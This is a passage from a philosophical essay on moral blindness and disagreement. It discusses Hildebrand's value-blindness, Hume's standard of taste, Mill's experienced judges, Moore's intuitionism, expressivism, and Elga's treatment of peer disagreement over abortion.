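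Hildebrand also revised his classification. *Fenomén „hodnotové slepoty“ v materiální hodnotové etice Dietricha von Hildebranda* (Bartoník, 2014) sets out the revised version with Hildebrand's examples from novels. Tom Jones condemns murder and treachery without hesitation but does not perceive the value of purity, because he is unwilling to fight his desires. Raskolnikov, in *Crime and Punishment*, kills an old woman because a theory has convinced him that he may. Others admire efficiency or energy so much that they do not notice cruelty. Hildebrand traced all of these cases to pride and craving, and treated blindness caused by tradition and upbringing separately. Raskolnikov does not seem to belong on the list, because he is not blind by the standard Hildebrand had set in 1922. According to Bartoník, Raskolnikov's belief is at fault, but he can still perceive moral values, which is why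 his conscience torments him after the murder.

Palliser argues that the case of the woman who accepts polygamy undermines Hildebrand's whole 1922 account. Hildebrand had said that moral blindness always comes from a culpable attitude. He then accepted a case in which it does not, but treated it as an exception instead of looking for a new explanation that would cover every kind of moral blindness.

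The problem seems to extend beyond one exception. According to Bartoník, Hildebrand continued to hold the men responsible because they profit from polygamy and can influence their society's customs. But these men grew up in the same society as the women and heard the same things about marriage. If upbringing can make a woman accept an arrangement that harms her, it can surely make a man accept one that suits him. He may also be selfish, but we do not need selfishness to explain why he approves. We would have some reason to suspect it if men approved of polygamy much more often than their sisters did. Even then, someone could answer that the sisters also had an interest, since they stood to lose from polygamy.

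The same doubt arises about Hildebrand's other cases. He held that upbringing did not account for Tom Jones's blindness to purity. But many real people grow up among adults who regard chastity as a harmless preference or a superstition. They resemble the woman who accepts polygamy, whom Hildebrand excused, so he needed a way to tell which people who see no value in chastity had learnt that view and which had blinded themselves.

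### Whether anyone is totally blind

Palliser also doubts that anyone is blind to the whole of morality. He points out that all of Hildebrand's examples are fictional. A novelist can invent a seducer to whom goodness means nothing, but Palliser thinks real seducers keep some idea of good and bad, however distorted, and that people who have committed terrible crimes have sometimes also acted nobly. Hildebrand's interpreters disagree about what is wrong with Don Juan. Palliser and *Von Hildebrand on the Roots of Moral Evil* present him as ruled by craving, whereas Bartoník makes him the embodiment of pride, a man who prefers intelligence, humour and honour to moral goodness. Perhaps both govern him, since Hildebrand thought the two usually go together. But if readers who know everything Don Juan says and does cannot tell which attitude governs him, it will be harder to tell with a real person.

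Palliser takes a more theoretical argument from Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas. The first principle of practical reason is that we should do good and avoid evil. Palliser says nobody can be ignorant of this principle, because without it we would have no reason to do one thing rather than another. Even the most ruthless seducer pursues his conquests because they appear good to him.

This argument does not refute Hildebrand, who could accept that Don Juan finds his conquests desirable. Hildebrand would call them merely satisfying, and he denied that Don Juan perceives anything as important in itself. A person can have reasons for acting without perceiving any moral value. Palliser's remark about the examples is more damaging, and answering it would require finding a real person who is totally blind to moral value. Some psychologists have looked for candidates among clinical patients.

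Aquinas's position is more moderate than Hildebrand's. According to Palliser, Aquinas thought that passion can prevent people from applying the first principle to a particular act, and that bad arguments or corrupt customs can erase the more specific rules, as they did among people who did not consider theft a sin. That allows for something like the married man's blindness, and for the woman who accepts polygamy.

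### Finding the attitude without assuming the verdict

Hildebrand's account could help settle a disagreement only if we could identify the guilty attitude without first deciding who was right. This is difficult with partial blindness. Suppose a man is honest and fair, even when he loses money and friends as a result, but sees no value in chastity. Hildebrand would say that his commitment to morality is conditional, because there is a pleasure he will not give up for it. But that shows a conditional commitment only if morality requires him to give up the pleasure. If it does not, he may have given up everything it does require. The diagnosis therefore assumes the judgement he disputes. He could say that he would give up casual sex tomorrow if he thought it wrong, but Hildebrand could reply that his true attitude lies deeper than what he sincerely believes about himself.

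The married man is easier to diagnose. We could ask him what he would think of a neighbour who behaved as he does, or remind him of what he said about such husbands last year. If he condemns the neighbour but excuses himself, and began doing so the month he met the woman, we have good evidence that passion has affected his judgement. We don't have to share Hildebrand's views on marriage to see this, because we are only comparing the man's verdicts with each other. We can conclude from the comparison that he is failing to apply a value he accepts, but not that fidelity matters.

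Blindness through habit is an intermediate case. We can also compare the liar with his earlier self, and we know that his remorse faded as he went on lying. But a woman who grew up in a strict sect, where she learnt that dancing was a sin, might lose her guilt in the same way. She feels terrible the first time she dances, slightly uneasy by the tenth, and nothing after a year. An elder of her sect would say that her conscience had gone numb, just as the liar's had. Most of us would say that she has only lost a scruple, while the liar has lost the ability to perceive a wrong, but we say this because we already think that lying is wrong and dancing is not.

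Another approach would be to look for pride and craving in matters on which both sides agree. Both would recognise these faults in a man who cheats his business partners and cannot bear to hear anyone else praised. If such men were much less likely than others to perceive the value of chastity or humility, Hildebrand would have some support from outside the dispute. That support would be limited, since people who ignore one rule may simply be inclined to ignore others, whether or not the rules are sound. The comparison would also require studying real people, whereas Hildebrand worked from typical cases and fictional characters.

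Palliser suggests that Hildebrand became more interested in moral blindness when he saw sincere Catholics welcome Hitler. Hildebrand, who opposed the Nazis publicly, was astounded to meet a woman who loved his book on liturgy and also approved of Hitler. The theory cannot have originated there, because he had published it about eleven years before Hitler took power, but the case helps show its appeal, since it is natural to say that the woman was blind to something. But we are confident of this because of what we know about Hitler. We know nothing about her pride or her cravings, and we would still think her wrong if we learnt that she was unusually humble.

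### Turning the diagnosis round

Hildebrand's opponents can explain his verdicts in the same way he explains theirs. Palliser asks whether the French philosopher Michel Foucault's way of life would help a person perceive the value of purity or seriously hinder them. He says he does not mean to dismiss anyone's arguments by attacking the person, only to point out that the sort of people we are influences our ethical theories. This is true, but an admirer of Foucault could ask whether a life of religious discipline helps a person perceive the value of sexual freedom.

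Nietzsche originally directed the idea of ressentiment at Christian morality. He thought that weak people who could not match the strong had taken revenge by calling strength evil and meekness good. Scheler defended Christian love against this charge and accused modern secular morality of ressentiment instead. Hildebrand ranked humility among the highest values and said that the proud cannot perceive it. A follower of Nietzsche would answer that people praise humility because they cannot achieve anything to be proud of. Each side can explain both why the other disagrees and why it rejects that explanation.

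Someone who accepted Hartmann's view could also consider Hildebrand blind without questioning the value of purity. Hartmann included both purity and richness of experience among the fundamental moral values, and he discussed the tension between them. Tom Jones might then perceive the value of a full and varied life but miss that of purity, while Hildebrand did the reverse. If so, someone who followed Hartmann would have no obvious reason to call only one of them blind.

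Hildebrand would probably have rejected the comparison, because he thought that we experience a value as belonging to the thing and as independent of our wishes. Even a selfish person, he said, can be moved by someone else's generosity. This is a good example because the selfish man has no motive for imagining what he sees. It also suggests that a bad attitude does not always blind someone to value. Nemes objects that an experience can be directed at something in the world and still depend on how people can interpret it. A man who is afraid of dogs, for instance, experiences the danger as belonging to the dog, even if the dog is harmless. Hildebrand therefore cannot infer that a value is objective from the way it appears to him, especially when it appears differently to someone else.

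Gamache (2024), in *Hildebrand, moral disagreement, and the concept of "morality"*, examines whether Hildebrand's distinction between moral and non-moral values can rescue his account of disagreement. Gamache concludes that this account of disagreement makes Hildebrand's theory of moral knowledge unsuitable for people disinclined to moral theology, and so of limited use in a purely philosophical theory. He ends by sketching what Hildebrand's ethics might look like without its notion of the "moral".

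Gamache's criticism seems right about the cases in which believers and unbelievers disagree, which are the ones where Hildebrand most needs the theory, though it may at first seem too severe. Hildebrand took pride and concupiscence (his term for the craving for pleasure) from Christian teaching, but *Von Hildebrand on the Roots of Moral Evil* argues that he turned them into descriptions of attitudes that anyone might observe. An atheist can agree that vain people miss things that others notice. She can even accept that purity is a value, as Hartmann did while dismissing attempts to base moral values on a higher religious value as metaphysical speculation. But she has less reason to accept that humility stands so high that only a person who has renounced pride can perceive it. Without that ranking, Hildebrand cannot take her failure to perceive humility's value as a sign that her commitment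 to morality is only conditional.

### People who regain their sight

Hildebrand's best reply would be that some people have been both blind and sighted and can compare the two. He himself appealed to conversion, in which a proud person gives up his pride and with it both his hatred of moral values and his inability to understand them. A convert remembers how things used to seem to him, so he can judge between the two states from experience of both, as John Stuart Mill wanted people to judge between pleasures. He may also be able to recognize things he could not before, such as the small humiliations he used to inflict on his colleagues and the reason an old friend stopped calling.

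The reply works well for the married man. Suppose the affair ends, and he says he had known it was a betrayal but had somehow stopped seeing it. His judgements before and after the passion agree, and only the one he made during it differs. That is a good reason to trust the other two, much as we trust what a man says sober over what he said drunk.

Conversions that change a person's whole outlook are harder to interpret, because they happen in both directions. A man enters a monastery and says he now sees the value of chastity, to which he had been blind. A woman leaves a convent and says she now sees the value of a kind of love she had learnt to fear. Each has held both outlooks and describes the earlier one as blindness. Each also remembers the old life from the standpoint of the new one, and may remember it as emptier or more confused than it was. Hildebrand would say that the monk has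 gained his sight and the former nun has lost hers, but he could not learn this from their reports, which are alike.

If Hartmann was right that our view of values is narrow and can shift, the monk and the former nun may both be telling the truth about what they have gained and overlooking what they have lost. We could ask the monk what was good about his old life, and the former nun what was good about the convent. If the monk can explain it so well that people who still live that way recognise what they love about it, he has probably added to the values he could see before. If he remembers only lust and boredom, he may have become blind to the values of his old life as he came to see new ones.

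## Wine tasters and Moore's friends: appeals to a better judge

The monk and the former nun might ask somebody with better judgement which of them sees more, but they would first have to agree on whom to ask. In his essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), David Hume tried to say what makes one person a better judge than another. He took his main example from *Don Quixote*. Two kinsmen of Sancho Panza taste a large barrel of old wine that everyone expects to be excellent. One says it is good apart from a slight taste of leather. The other also finds it good, but notices a taste of iron. People laugh at them both, but when somebody empties the barrel, there is an old key at the bottom, tied to a leather thong.

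Like the label on the bottle of PTC, the key is evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's palate. It shows that both men were right and the people who laughed at them were wrong, but also that each man had missed what the other noticed. If they had argued before anyone emptied the barrel, each could have accused the other of imagining things, and both would have been wrong. The key does not show that a taste of leather makes a wine worse. Nobody in the story disputes that it does, whereas Ben may agree with Ana about everything in the joke and still deny that it made the joke bad.

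Hume thought the kinsmen would have had the finer palates even if nobody had emptied the barrel, though it would have been harder to convince the bystanders. In his view beauty is a matter of feeling and not a quality in things, but some qualities in things are naturally suited to produce the feeling. Most people miss these qualities when they are faint or mixed with many others. He called the ability to notice all of them "delicacy of taste".

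He also explained how to prove a bad critic wrong when there is no key. We show the critic a general principle, illustrate it with examples he responds to, and show that it also covers the case where he felt nothing. Suppose a man admires a novel in which the characters keep telling each other things they already know. A friend shows him a bad play in which a butler informs the maid, who has worked beside him for twenty years, that their master is a widower. The man laughs at the clumsy line. The friend opens the novel at a page where the hero does the same thing in better prose. Unless the man can point to a relevant difference, he has to admit that he missed something that is a fault by his own standards.

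This is a good method, and it resembles the comparison that exposed the married man, who condemned in his neighbour what he excused in himself. It also has the same limit, because the friend needs an example strong enough for the man to react to. If the man finds nothing clumsy about the butler either, the argument cannot start. So the method can show that someone's taste is dull, but it cannot help with someone who does not respond to the quality at any strength.

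### The five marks of a good critic

Hume thought that most people's feelings about art are unreliable for ordinary reasons, much as a man with a fever cannot trust his palate. A good critic has five qualifications:

- Good sense, because a critic has to understand how the parts of a work fit together and what the work is for. A speech should persuade, and a history should instruct.
- Delicacy, without which a critic notices only the coarser qualities of a work.
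- Practice, both with the art in general and with the work itself, since a first reading is hurried and confused.
- Comparison. Someone who has seen few paintings will admire any bright daub.
- Freedom from prejudice. A critic must forget that the author is a friend or a rival, and must take up the position of the audience for whom the author wrote.

Hume's standard of taste is the joint verdict of critics who have good sense, delicate taste, practice, experience in comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. He did not make it entirely clear whether their agreement makes a work beautiful or is only the best evidence that it is. On the first reading, which is a response-dependence view, the critics cannot all be wrong. The second leaves more room for error. Any one critic can misjudge a work, and conceivably they could all misjudge it at once, which suggests that they are responding to something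 they could miss.

Hume calls a difference in taste blameless when it comes from temperament or from the manners of one's age and country, and he says that we look in vain for a standard to settle it. A man may love Ovid best at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. Some readers prefer comedy and others tragedy, and people enjoy characters whose customs resemble their own. A critic goes wrong only if he condemns everything outside his favourite kind. By this test, Tom Jones and Hildebrand might both be like readers with different favourite authors, so long as neither denied that the other had found something worth loving.

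Hume could make allowances for princesses who fetch their own water, but he could not enjoy the cruelty of Homer's heroes, and he would not have tolerated Tom Jones's conduct if he thought it vicious. He believed that a man who is confident of his moral standard is right not to bend it for any writer. This is hard to reconcile with the start of the essay, where he observes that people call each other barbarous and that equal assurance on all sides ought to make anyone hesitate. His confidence led him to dismiss the Quran as "wild and absurd" in a few sentences. A Muslim reader could fairly ask whether he had put himself in the position of its audience, as his fifth mark of a good judge requires.

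### Whether Hume argues in a circle

Hume's standard would be circular if we defined good critics as people who admire good poems, and good poems as the ones good critics admire. Hume raised this difficulty himself. He replied that whether someone has the five marks of a good critic is a question of fact, which we can investigate like any other, and that everyone agrees these qualities are worth having.

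The reply works well for some of the marks of a good judge. We can find out how many operas a critic has heard, and whether she is married to one of the singers, without deciding whether the performance was any good. We can test a wine taster's delicacy by adding a measured amount of something to one glass and seeing whether he can tell which. None of these checks assumes the disputed verdict, so the appeal to a better judge is less circular than it looks.

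It is harder to agree on what follows from the facts. Consider a man who has watched four hundred bullfights. He has practice and has compared many matadors, so he can tell a skilful pass from a lucky one where a newcomer sees only a man, a cape and a bleeding animal. He will say that the newcomer is squeamish and lacks the experience to judge. The newcomer will say that four hundred bullfights have hardened him, just as repeated lies dulled the liar's remorse. They agree about how many he has seen but not about whether this makes him a better or a worse judge. Everyone may value practice and delicacy in general, as Hume said, and still disagree about whether a particular training has sharpened or dulled a person's perception.

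Hume also appealed to the test of time. Authority or prejudice can make a bad poet popular for a while, but Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome and, two thousand years later, in Paris and London. Hume thought literary reputations were steadier than scientific ones, since Aristotle and Descartes had lost their authority while Virgil and Terence kept theirs. His own examples only partly support him. Homer, Virgil and Milton have lasted, but he also thought that calling John Bunyan the equal of Joseph Addison was as absurd as saying that a pond was as big as the ocean, and today *The Pilgrim's Progress* probably has more admirers than Addison's essays. Time is also a poor test of morals, because people can approve of a practice for centuries when those who suffer from it have no say.

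A better reply is that people can often test a critic's advice for themselves. Hume noticed that many people who sense beauty only faintly on their own can enjoy a fine stroke once somebody points it out. If a critic repeatedly tells me what to listen for, and I then hear and enjoy it, I have good reason to trust her about the next piece. Ana might tell Ben to watch the guest's face the next time someone makes such a joke. If he then feels what she felt, he was inattentive or dull earlier, so we need not call him blind.

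Even this would not prove that there is one standard for everybody. In *Aesthetic Judge-Dependence and Expertise*, Kölbel (2016) argues that whether someone is correct to call a thing beautiful can depend on that person's own characteristics, and tries to explain why there still seem to be experts. One possible explanation is that a film critic who has a temperament like mine, and has seen far more films, can predict what I would enjoy. Someone with a different temperament would do better with a different critic.

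### Mill's experienced judges

John Stuart Mill proposed a simpler qualification in *Utilitarianism* (1861). To find out which of two pleasures is more valuable, we ask people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them decidedly prefer one, and not because they feel they ought to, that pleasure is more valuable. If they disagree, the majority decides. A fool may think his life is better than that of Socrates, but in Mill's view only Socrates knows both sides of the question.

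Mill's test is attractive because we can pick the judges by their past, without first deciding which pleasure is better. But experience changes people. Most adults who like beer disliked it at first, and would now choose it over the lemonade they loved as children. They may have learnt to perceive something in beer, or they may simply have come to like it. If a blind tasting shows that they can now tell apart two beers that once seemed equally nasty, they perceive more than they did. That would not show that beer is the better drink, and they may have lost a child's delight in lemonade.

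Mill saw part of this problem. He asked for judges who are equally capable of appreciating and enjoying both pleasures, which excludes anyone who only remembers one of them, and probably the monk and the former nun. This requirement also helped him explain why some people who have known higher pleasures later give them up for lower ones. He said that the capacity for nobler feelings is a tender plant, which dies easily if a person's work and company do not nourish it. People who have lost this capacity are no longer choosing between two pleasures, because they can feel only the lower one.

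Some people who prefer lower pleasures must have lost the capacity to enjoy higher ones, as Mill claimed. But it would be too easy to say this of everyone who prefers them, just as a heroin user could say that former users have forgotten how good heroin is. We would need evidence of the lost capacity other than the preference itself. Suppose a woman who used to read poetry every night now watches quiz shows. If she can still hear when an actor spoils a line of verse, and is still moved when he gets it right, she seems to be a competent judge who prefers quiz shows. Mill was confident that there would be few such people, but he never surveyed them.

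### Vintage port

In 1938 the economist John Maynard Keynes described how he and his friends had settled disagreements about value when they were young. They followed the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore, whose *Principia Ethica* appeared in 1903. Moore held that goodness is a simple property that, like yellow, cannot be defined, but that it is not a natural property and the senses do not detect it. According to extracts from Keynes's memoir, *My Early Beliefs*, on the website Wittgenstein's Logic of Language, the friends thought they apprehended good exactly as they apprehended green. They cared about states of mind, chiefly their own, and thought they knew which ones were good by "direct inspection", which it was useless to argue about.

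But they did disagree, and in the memoir Keynes gives their two explanations. One was that the two parties were not judging quite the same thing. Moore taught that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, so a small difference in the object could make a large difference in its worth. The other was that some people had sharper judgement, just as some people can judge a vintage port and others cannot. As far as Keynes remembered, they usually preferred the second.

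In practice, Keynes says, whoever sounded most certain won the argument. Moore would greet a remark with a gasp of incredulity and stare as if either he or the speaker must be mad, and no reply was possible. Keynes called their discussions a kind of combat, in which strength of character counted for more than subtlety of mind. Moore's own book did not justify arguing this way. He wrote in its preface that every way of coming to know a true proposition can also lead us to accept a false one, so a strong intuition did not guarantee truth.

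The comparison with port is less helpful than Moore's friends supposed. A bottle of port has a shipper and a year, so a taster who can name them from an unmarked glass has shown that he perceives something, even if it remains open how consistently wine judges rate quality. There is no similar blind test for Moore's judgments about the value of states of mind. Wittgenstein's Logic of Language makes a similar point about green, which we can explain with a colour chart. The nearest thing to a chart for goodness is a set of examples of good and evil deeds, and people in a dispute like that of Moore's friends would disagree about which examples belong on it.

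The other explanation was better, at least at first. The friends' most common question was "What exactly do you mean?", and asking it must have ended many disputes. But Moore went further and claimed that once we understand the question clearly, the main answer is so obvious that it risks sounding like a platitude. On that view, anyone who still disagreed had to be confused or obtuse. The appeal to small differences also became too convenient. Two people who imagine the same friendship will always imagine it slightly differently, so any disagreement could be blamed on that difference and none could count against anyone's intuition.

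Keynes mocked the method, but he wrote in the same memoir that he saw no reason to abandon the fundamental intuitions of *Principia Ethica*. The two positions are consistent, because friendship and beauty can be valuable even if the method of settling disputes about them is bad.

### Conflicting intuitions and the demand for a criterion

A. J. Ayer turned the difficulty into an objection in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). What seems certain to one person may seem doubtful or false to another, so an appeal to intuition is worthless as a test unless we have a criterion for deciding between conflicting intuitions. Ayer thought there was no such criterion for moral judgements, and that people who say they know their own judgement is right tell us only about their own psychology. He also thought that when we accuse an opponent of moral blindness, by saying that his moral sense is distorted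 or undeveloped, we mean only that his values differ from ours and that we disapprove of them.

P. F. Strawson and Patrick Nowell-Smith, who criticised intuitionism in the following two decades, both contrasted moral disagreement with colour blindness. A colour-blind man can learn of his condition from tests whose results he accepts. He sees that other people, working separately, sort coloured wools into the same piles, and that he cannot. Someone accused of moral blindness has no comparable reason to defer to others. Sarah McGrath makes the related point that we have no independent check on who has moral expertise.

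Intuitionists reply that perception as a whole has no outside check either. If I doubt my eyes, I can touch the thing, ask other people or use an instrument, but then I have to trust my fingers, my ears, or my eyes again when I read the dial. The intuitionist Michael Huemer argues that a general demand for independent confirmation would rule out perception and memory along with moral intuition. He thinks we may trust how things seem to us until we have grounds for doubt.

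This is a good answer to someone who rejects intuition merely because nothing else supports it, but it does less to answer Ayer, who asked how to decide between two people whose intuitions conflict. Fox and Noller also had to trust their eyes to read the marks under the cups, but they trusted them equally, so the marks settled their dispute about taste. Moore's friends had no equally trusted way to settle a dispute about what is good. Once Ana learns that Ben sees nothing wrong with the joke, she may already have the grounds for doubt that Huemer mentions.

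In 1930 W. D. Ross had offered a way to sort intuitions by comparing the moral convictions of thoughtful, well-educated people to a scientist's observations. A scientist discards an observation as an illusion when it conflicts with more accurate ones, and we should discard a conviction when it conflicts with others that stand up better to reflection. Robert Audi adds that a moral principle can be self-evident without being obvious. Anyone who understands it adequately is justified in believing it, but that understanding may take time, and someone who has it may still not believe the principle. On this view we can start with cases that both parties understand well and work towards the disputed one, much as the friend did with the butler and the novel.

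Careful reflection will resolve some disagreements, but two people can each reflect carefully, arrive at consistent convictions, and still disagree with each other. Ross's appeal to thoughtful and well-educated people also brings back Hume's question of how to identify the better judges, since a bullfighting enthusiast might well be thoughtful and well educated.

### Trusting a practice

Terence Cuneo and two other realists, John Bengson and Russ Shafer-Landau, have tried to defend moral intuitions by looking beyond the individual. Backes, Eklund and Michaelson, in *Should Moral Intuitionism Go Social?*, set out this defence and criticise it. Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau regard having moral intuitions as a shared practice, like perceiving or doing arithmetic, and argue that the results of a practice are trustworthy when it is in good working order and its results broadly fit together.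 They give six conditions that together are enough for good working order:

- Many members of the community take part in the practice over time.
- Taking part has become second nature to them.
- They have sophisticated ways of criticising the results and correcting errors.
- The practice helps them to achieve things, such as making accurate predictions or pursuing shared ends.
- Its results do not conflict on a massive scale, and they support one another.
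- Its results also fit those of other practices in good order.

Backes and colleagues doubt that the first two conditions make any difference to truth. They imagine a scientist, Albert, with a reliable new method for telling strains of coronavirus apart. Only his laboratory knows the method, and everyone there has to work through a checklist to use it. The method would be no more reliable, and might be less so, if thousands of people used it without thinking. As for the last two conditions, beliefs can fit together perfectly and still be false or monstrous. They mention the men of Gilead in Margaret Atwood's novel *The Handmaid's Tale*, whose moral outlook we can easily imagine being more consistent.

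The methods of criticism look more promising, but astrologers could use most of them too. They could make sure that people are in a fit condition to judge, for example by being sober, and they could reflect on the practitioners their community most admires. As evidence of achievement, Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau say that good moral intuitions help people sustain loving relationships and earn trust. Backes and colleagues accept that this may be true, but they do not think it shows that the intuitions are accurate, whereas being able to control the environment in fine detail is some evidence for a scientific theory. This seems to dismiss the moral evidence a little too quickly. If the disputed claim is that humiliating people harms friendships, then people who act on it and keep their friends have some evidence for it. But that claim is about the effects of humiliation, and Ben could accept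 it.

Defenders of moral intuition can point out that people also disagree about colours and usually settle the matter by looking again in better light. Backes and colleagues answer with the photograph of a dress that divided internet users in 2015. Some saw the dress as blue and black, others as white and gold, and looking again did not help. The real dress was blue and black, so there was a right answer about its colour, but the people who saw white and gold were not colour-blind. The photograph gave few clues about the lighting, and people's visual systems interpreted the lighting differently.

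Backes and colleagues conclude that perception gives consistent results only in the conditions for which it evolved, and they suspect that the same is true of moral intuition. We plausibly learnt to think about responsibility in a world where our actions had direct and visible effects on other people. One more flight or hamburger today almost certainly makes no traceable difference. Only some people's intuitions follow the rule that nobody is responsible for what they did not cause. If this is right, two people can disagree about flying without either lacking a moral sense that the other has.

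### Whether every disagreement involves a fault

In *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), Crispin Wright proposed a test for subjects in which disagreement does show that somebody has gone wrong. He said that a subject has "cognitive command" if we can know in advance that any difference of opinion in it involves a cognitive shortcoming, unless the difference can be excused by vagueness or something similar. The shortcoming may be that one person has less information, is judging in poor conditions, or is prejudiced or otherwise not working properly. Wright compared people with cameras. If two cameras point at the same scene in good light and their pictures differ, at least one camera must be faulty.

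Wright thought that comedy lacks cognitive command, meaning that Ana and Ben could both listen carefully to the same joke and disagree about whether it was funny without either having missed anything. Ana can say that Ben is blind to the joke's cruelty only if cruelty differs from funniness in this respect. She cannot show that it does just by saying that one of them must hold a false belief and that a false belief is a shortcoming, because someone who found the joke funny could say the same about anyone who did not laugh. She has to identify what has gone wrong with Ben apart from his disagreeing with her.

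The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral disagreement explains an argument that William Tolhurst published in 1987. Tolhurst assumes that if a person's belief is justified, nobody who is like that person in every way that bears on justification could believe the opposite. But for any moral claim a person accepts, there could be someone who shares all her non-moral beliefs, reasons just as well, and denies the claim. If nothing else bears on justification, her belief is not justified, and neither is any other moral belief, at least as realists understand moral beliefs. This follows even if no such person exists.

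One can resist the argument by denying that two people must always draw the same conclusion from the same evidence. Ana's belief might then be justified, but so might her opponent's, and she would have no ground for calling the opponent blind. Tolhurst thought a realist would do better to say that Ana has a special ability to detect moral truth and her opponent lacks it. He warned that this claim needs considerable theoretical support, because the realist would have to show that a theory that includes such an ability explains moral and non-moral phenomena better than its rivals do. He left open whether anyone could show this.

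Astronomers have also posited unseen things that then needed independent evidence. In the 1840s Urbain Le Verrier posited an unseen planet to explain irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and observers found Neptune close to where he had predicted. He later posited another planet, Vulcan, to explain the orbit of Mercury. Nobody ever confirmed a sighting, and Einstein eventually explained the orbit without it. If the only evidence for a special moral ability is that some people disagree with us, then that ability, like Vulcan, lacks independent confirmation. For PTC, biologists found the receptor, which explained both which families could taste the powder and why the two chemists had disagreed.

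### Calling someone insensitive without a special sense

Expressivists think that Ana can criticise Ben without taking on that obligation, because they deny that a moral disagreement has to be a conflict between beliefs about moral facts. Charles Stevenson, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral epistemology, held that two people can disagree in attitude even if their moral views are neither true nor false. Ana is against telling such jokes and Ben is not, and they cannot both get their way at the next dinner.

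So far this sounds like Ayer's view that talk of an undeveloped moral sense only expresses disapproval. Simon Blackburn, a later expressivist, takes that disapproval more seriously. In *Spreading the Word* (1984), he describes a moral sensibility as a tendency to form certain attitudes in response to one's beliefs about a situation. We also have attitudes towards these tendencies, admiring some and thinking others coarse, inflexible or insensitive. When Ana calls Ben insensitive, she is objecting to how he reacts, or fails to react, to someone's humiliation. She can give reasons, such as that he laughed before he had looked at the guest, without having to claim that he lacks an organ for detecting cruelty.

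She also need not accept that Ben's attitude is as good as hers, since calling them equally good would itself be a moral judgement, and one she rejects. But her criticism no longer explains why they disagree. That explanation has to come from ordinary psychology, perhaps from Ben's upbringing or what he was attending to. Ben can criticise her in the same way, calling her sensibility prim because she took offence on behalf of a man who was enjoying himself.

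Blackburn wanted expressivists to be able to doubt themselves as well. On his account, I can think that I may be wrong because I can imagine improving my sensibility, for instance by becoming better informed or more imaginative, and then giving up my current attitude. Andy Egan objected in 2007 that this leaves out one kind of mistake. Suppose Ana's attitude would survive every change she would count as an improvement. On Blackburn's account, she cannot then be wrong about the joke by her own lights. But she can still think Ben is wrong, even if his attitude would also survive every change he would count as an improvement. In that case, Ana can make sense of the idea that Ben is incurably blind to something, but not of the idea that she is, and the same is true of Ben with regard to her.

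## Two friends divided over abortion: disagreement as evidence against the other side

Hume and Mill looked for judges whom both sides of a dispute could accept. Two friends who argue about politics rarely have such a judge, so each has to decide how much weight to give the other's opinion. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) imagines Ann and Beth, friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. They have also discussed whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain terminally ill infants, and whether rights are central to ethics, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions too. Elga argues that, for this reason, Ann need not give Beth's opinion about abortion the same weight as her own. If he is right, Ann may keep her view, but it does not follow that she may call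 Beth blind.

### Splitting the bill

The Victorian moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that if another person's judgement contradicts mine, and I have no more reason to think that they are mistaken than that I am, I should be neutral for the time being. Conciliationists hold a similar view about disagreements between epistemic peers, people who are equally well placed to judge the question.

Vavova (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, illustrates their view with two friends who split a restaurant bill. They have done this many times, and when their answers have differed, each has been right equally often. Tonight one calculates that she owes $43, and the other gets $49. Nearly everyone in the debate agrees that both should be less confident in their answers.

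Conciliationists explain this verdict with a principle David Christensen calls Independence. When I decide how far to trust someone who disagrees with me, I must not rely on the disputed belief or the reasoning that led me to it. Without this restriction, I could say, "The answer is $43, so you must have made a mistake", and dismiss a roomful of accountants in the same way.

Elga supports giving peers' opinions equal weight with an example about horse races. Two friends who think they are equally good at seeing which horse has won watch a long series of races without being told the results. Suppose one friend were entitled to be 70% confident of being right whenever they disagreed. After a hundred disagreements, she could conclude that she had been right in about seventy, and so that she was the better judge. But she could not have learned this just by comparing her answers with her friend's.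 Elga adds that the conclusion would be unwarranted even if she really had judged the races better.

Shock at the other person's answer can sometimes justify favoring your own. In an example of Christensen's that Elga discusses, two friends share a modest dinner, and one says that they owe $28 each while the other says $280. The one who got $28 may reasonably trust her own answer, because an answer that strikes her as insane is much more likely to be a slip. But if her friend finds $28 equally insane, and each has had to back down in about half of their past disputes of this sort, Elga thinks that neither answer deserves more trust than the other.

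This matters because people often accuse others of blindness out of shock. Ann may find Beth's view of abortion so cruel to women that she thinks Beth must be missing something, while Beth finds Ann's view so callous towards the unborn that she thinks the same of Ann. To know whose shock was the better guide, they would need a record of who was right in earlier disputes. Friends who share restaurant bills can build such a record because they can always check the arithmetic.

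### What Ann holds against Beth

Elga counts someone as my peer if I think each of us is equally likely to be mistaken if we disagree. Others define a peer as someone with the same evidence and the same intellectual virtues. Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *The epistemology of moral disagreement*, prefers a definition like Elga's, because a professional mathematician has greater mathematical ability than most of us but is no more likely to be right about 4 × 12. On this definition, Ann can think Beth is as clever, honest and well informed as she is, but still expect her to be wrong about abortion.

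If the friends disagreed about 5,243,324 × 922, Ann could set aside her own calculation and judge Beth by her training and past results. When they disagree about abortion, Ann can set aside her reasoning about abortion, but she still has her opinions about souls, infants and rights. Those opinions imply that Beth is usually wrong about such matters. So Ann does not regard Beth as a peer on this question, and she can accept that peers' opinions deserve equal weight without having to suspend judgement about abortion.

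One objection is that Ann has assumed she is right about the related questions, when she should set them all aside because she and Beth disagree about them too. Elga replies that this would remove so much of Ann's outlook that there would be no fact about what she thought of Beth. He compares it with asking what you would think of Jennifer Lopez if you set aside your belief that human beings have bodies. You can set aside what the tabloids say about her and still have an opinion, but if you set aside a belief that basic, the question has no answer. Ann may know that Beth is good at mathematics and a shrewd film critic, but she cannot use this either, because her views on which abilities go with good moral judgement are part of the outlook she has set aside.

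The reply may let Ann keep her view, but it does not justify calling Beth blind. If Ann cannot assess Beth without relying on the disputed opinions, she cannot show that Beth is the worse judge, and Beth can say the same about Ann.

Even if Beth were wrong about every question in the cluster, she might not be blind to any value. Suppose she believes that every human being has a soul from conception. That belief could lead her to condemn abortion, to oppose withholding treatment from dying infants, and to insist on rights that no benefit to others can outweigh. If there are no souls, one false belief would have produced several wrong answers. Ann and Beth might both perceive the value of a person's life and disagree only about when there is a person. A long list of supposed errors is strong evidence of blindness to a value only if the errors arose independently.

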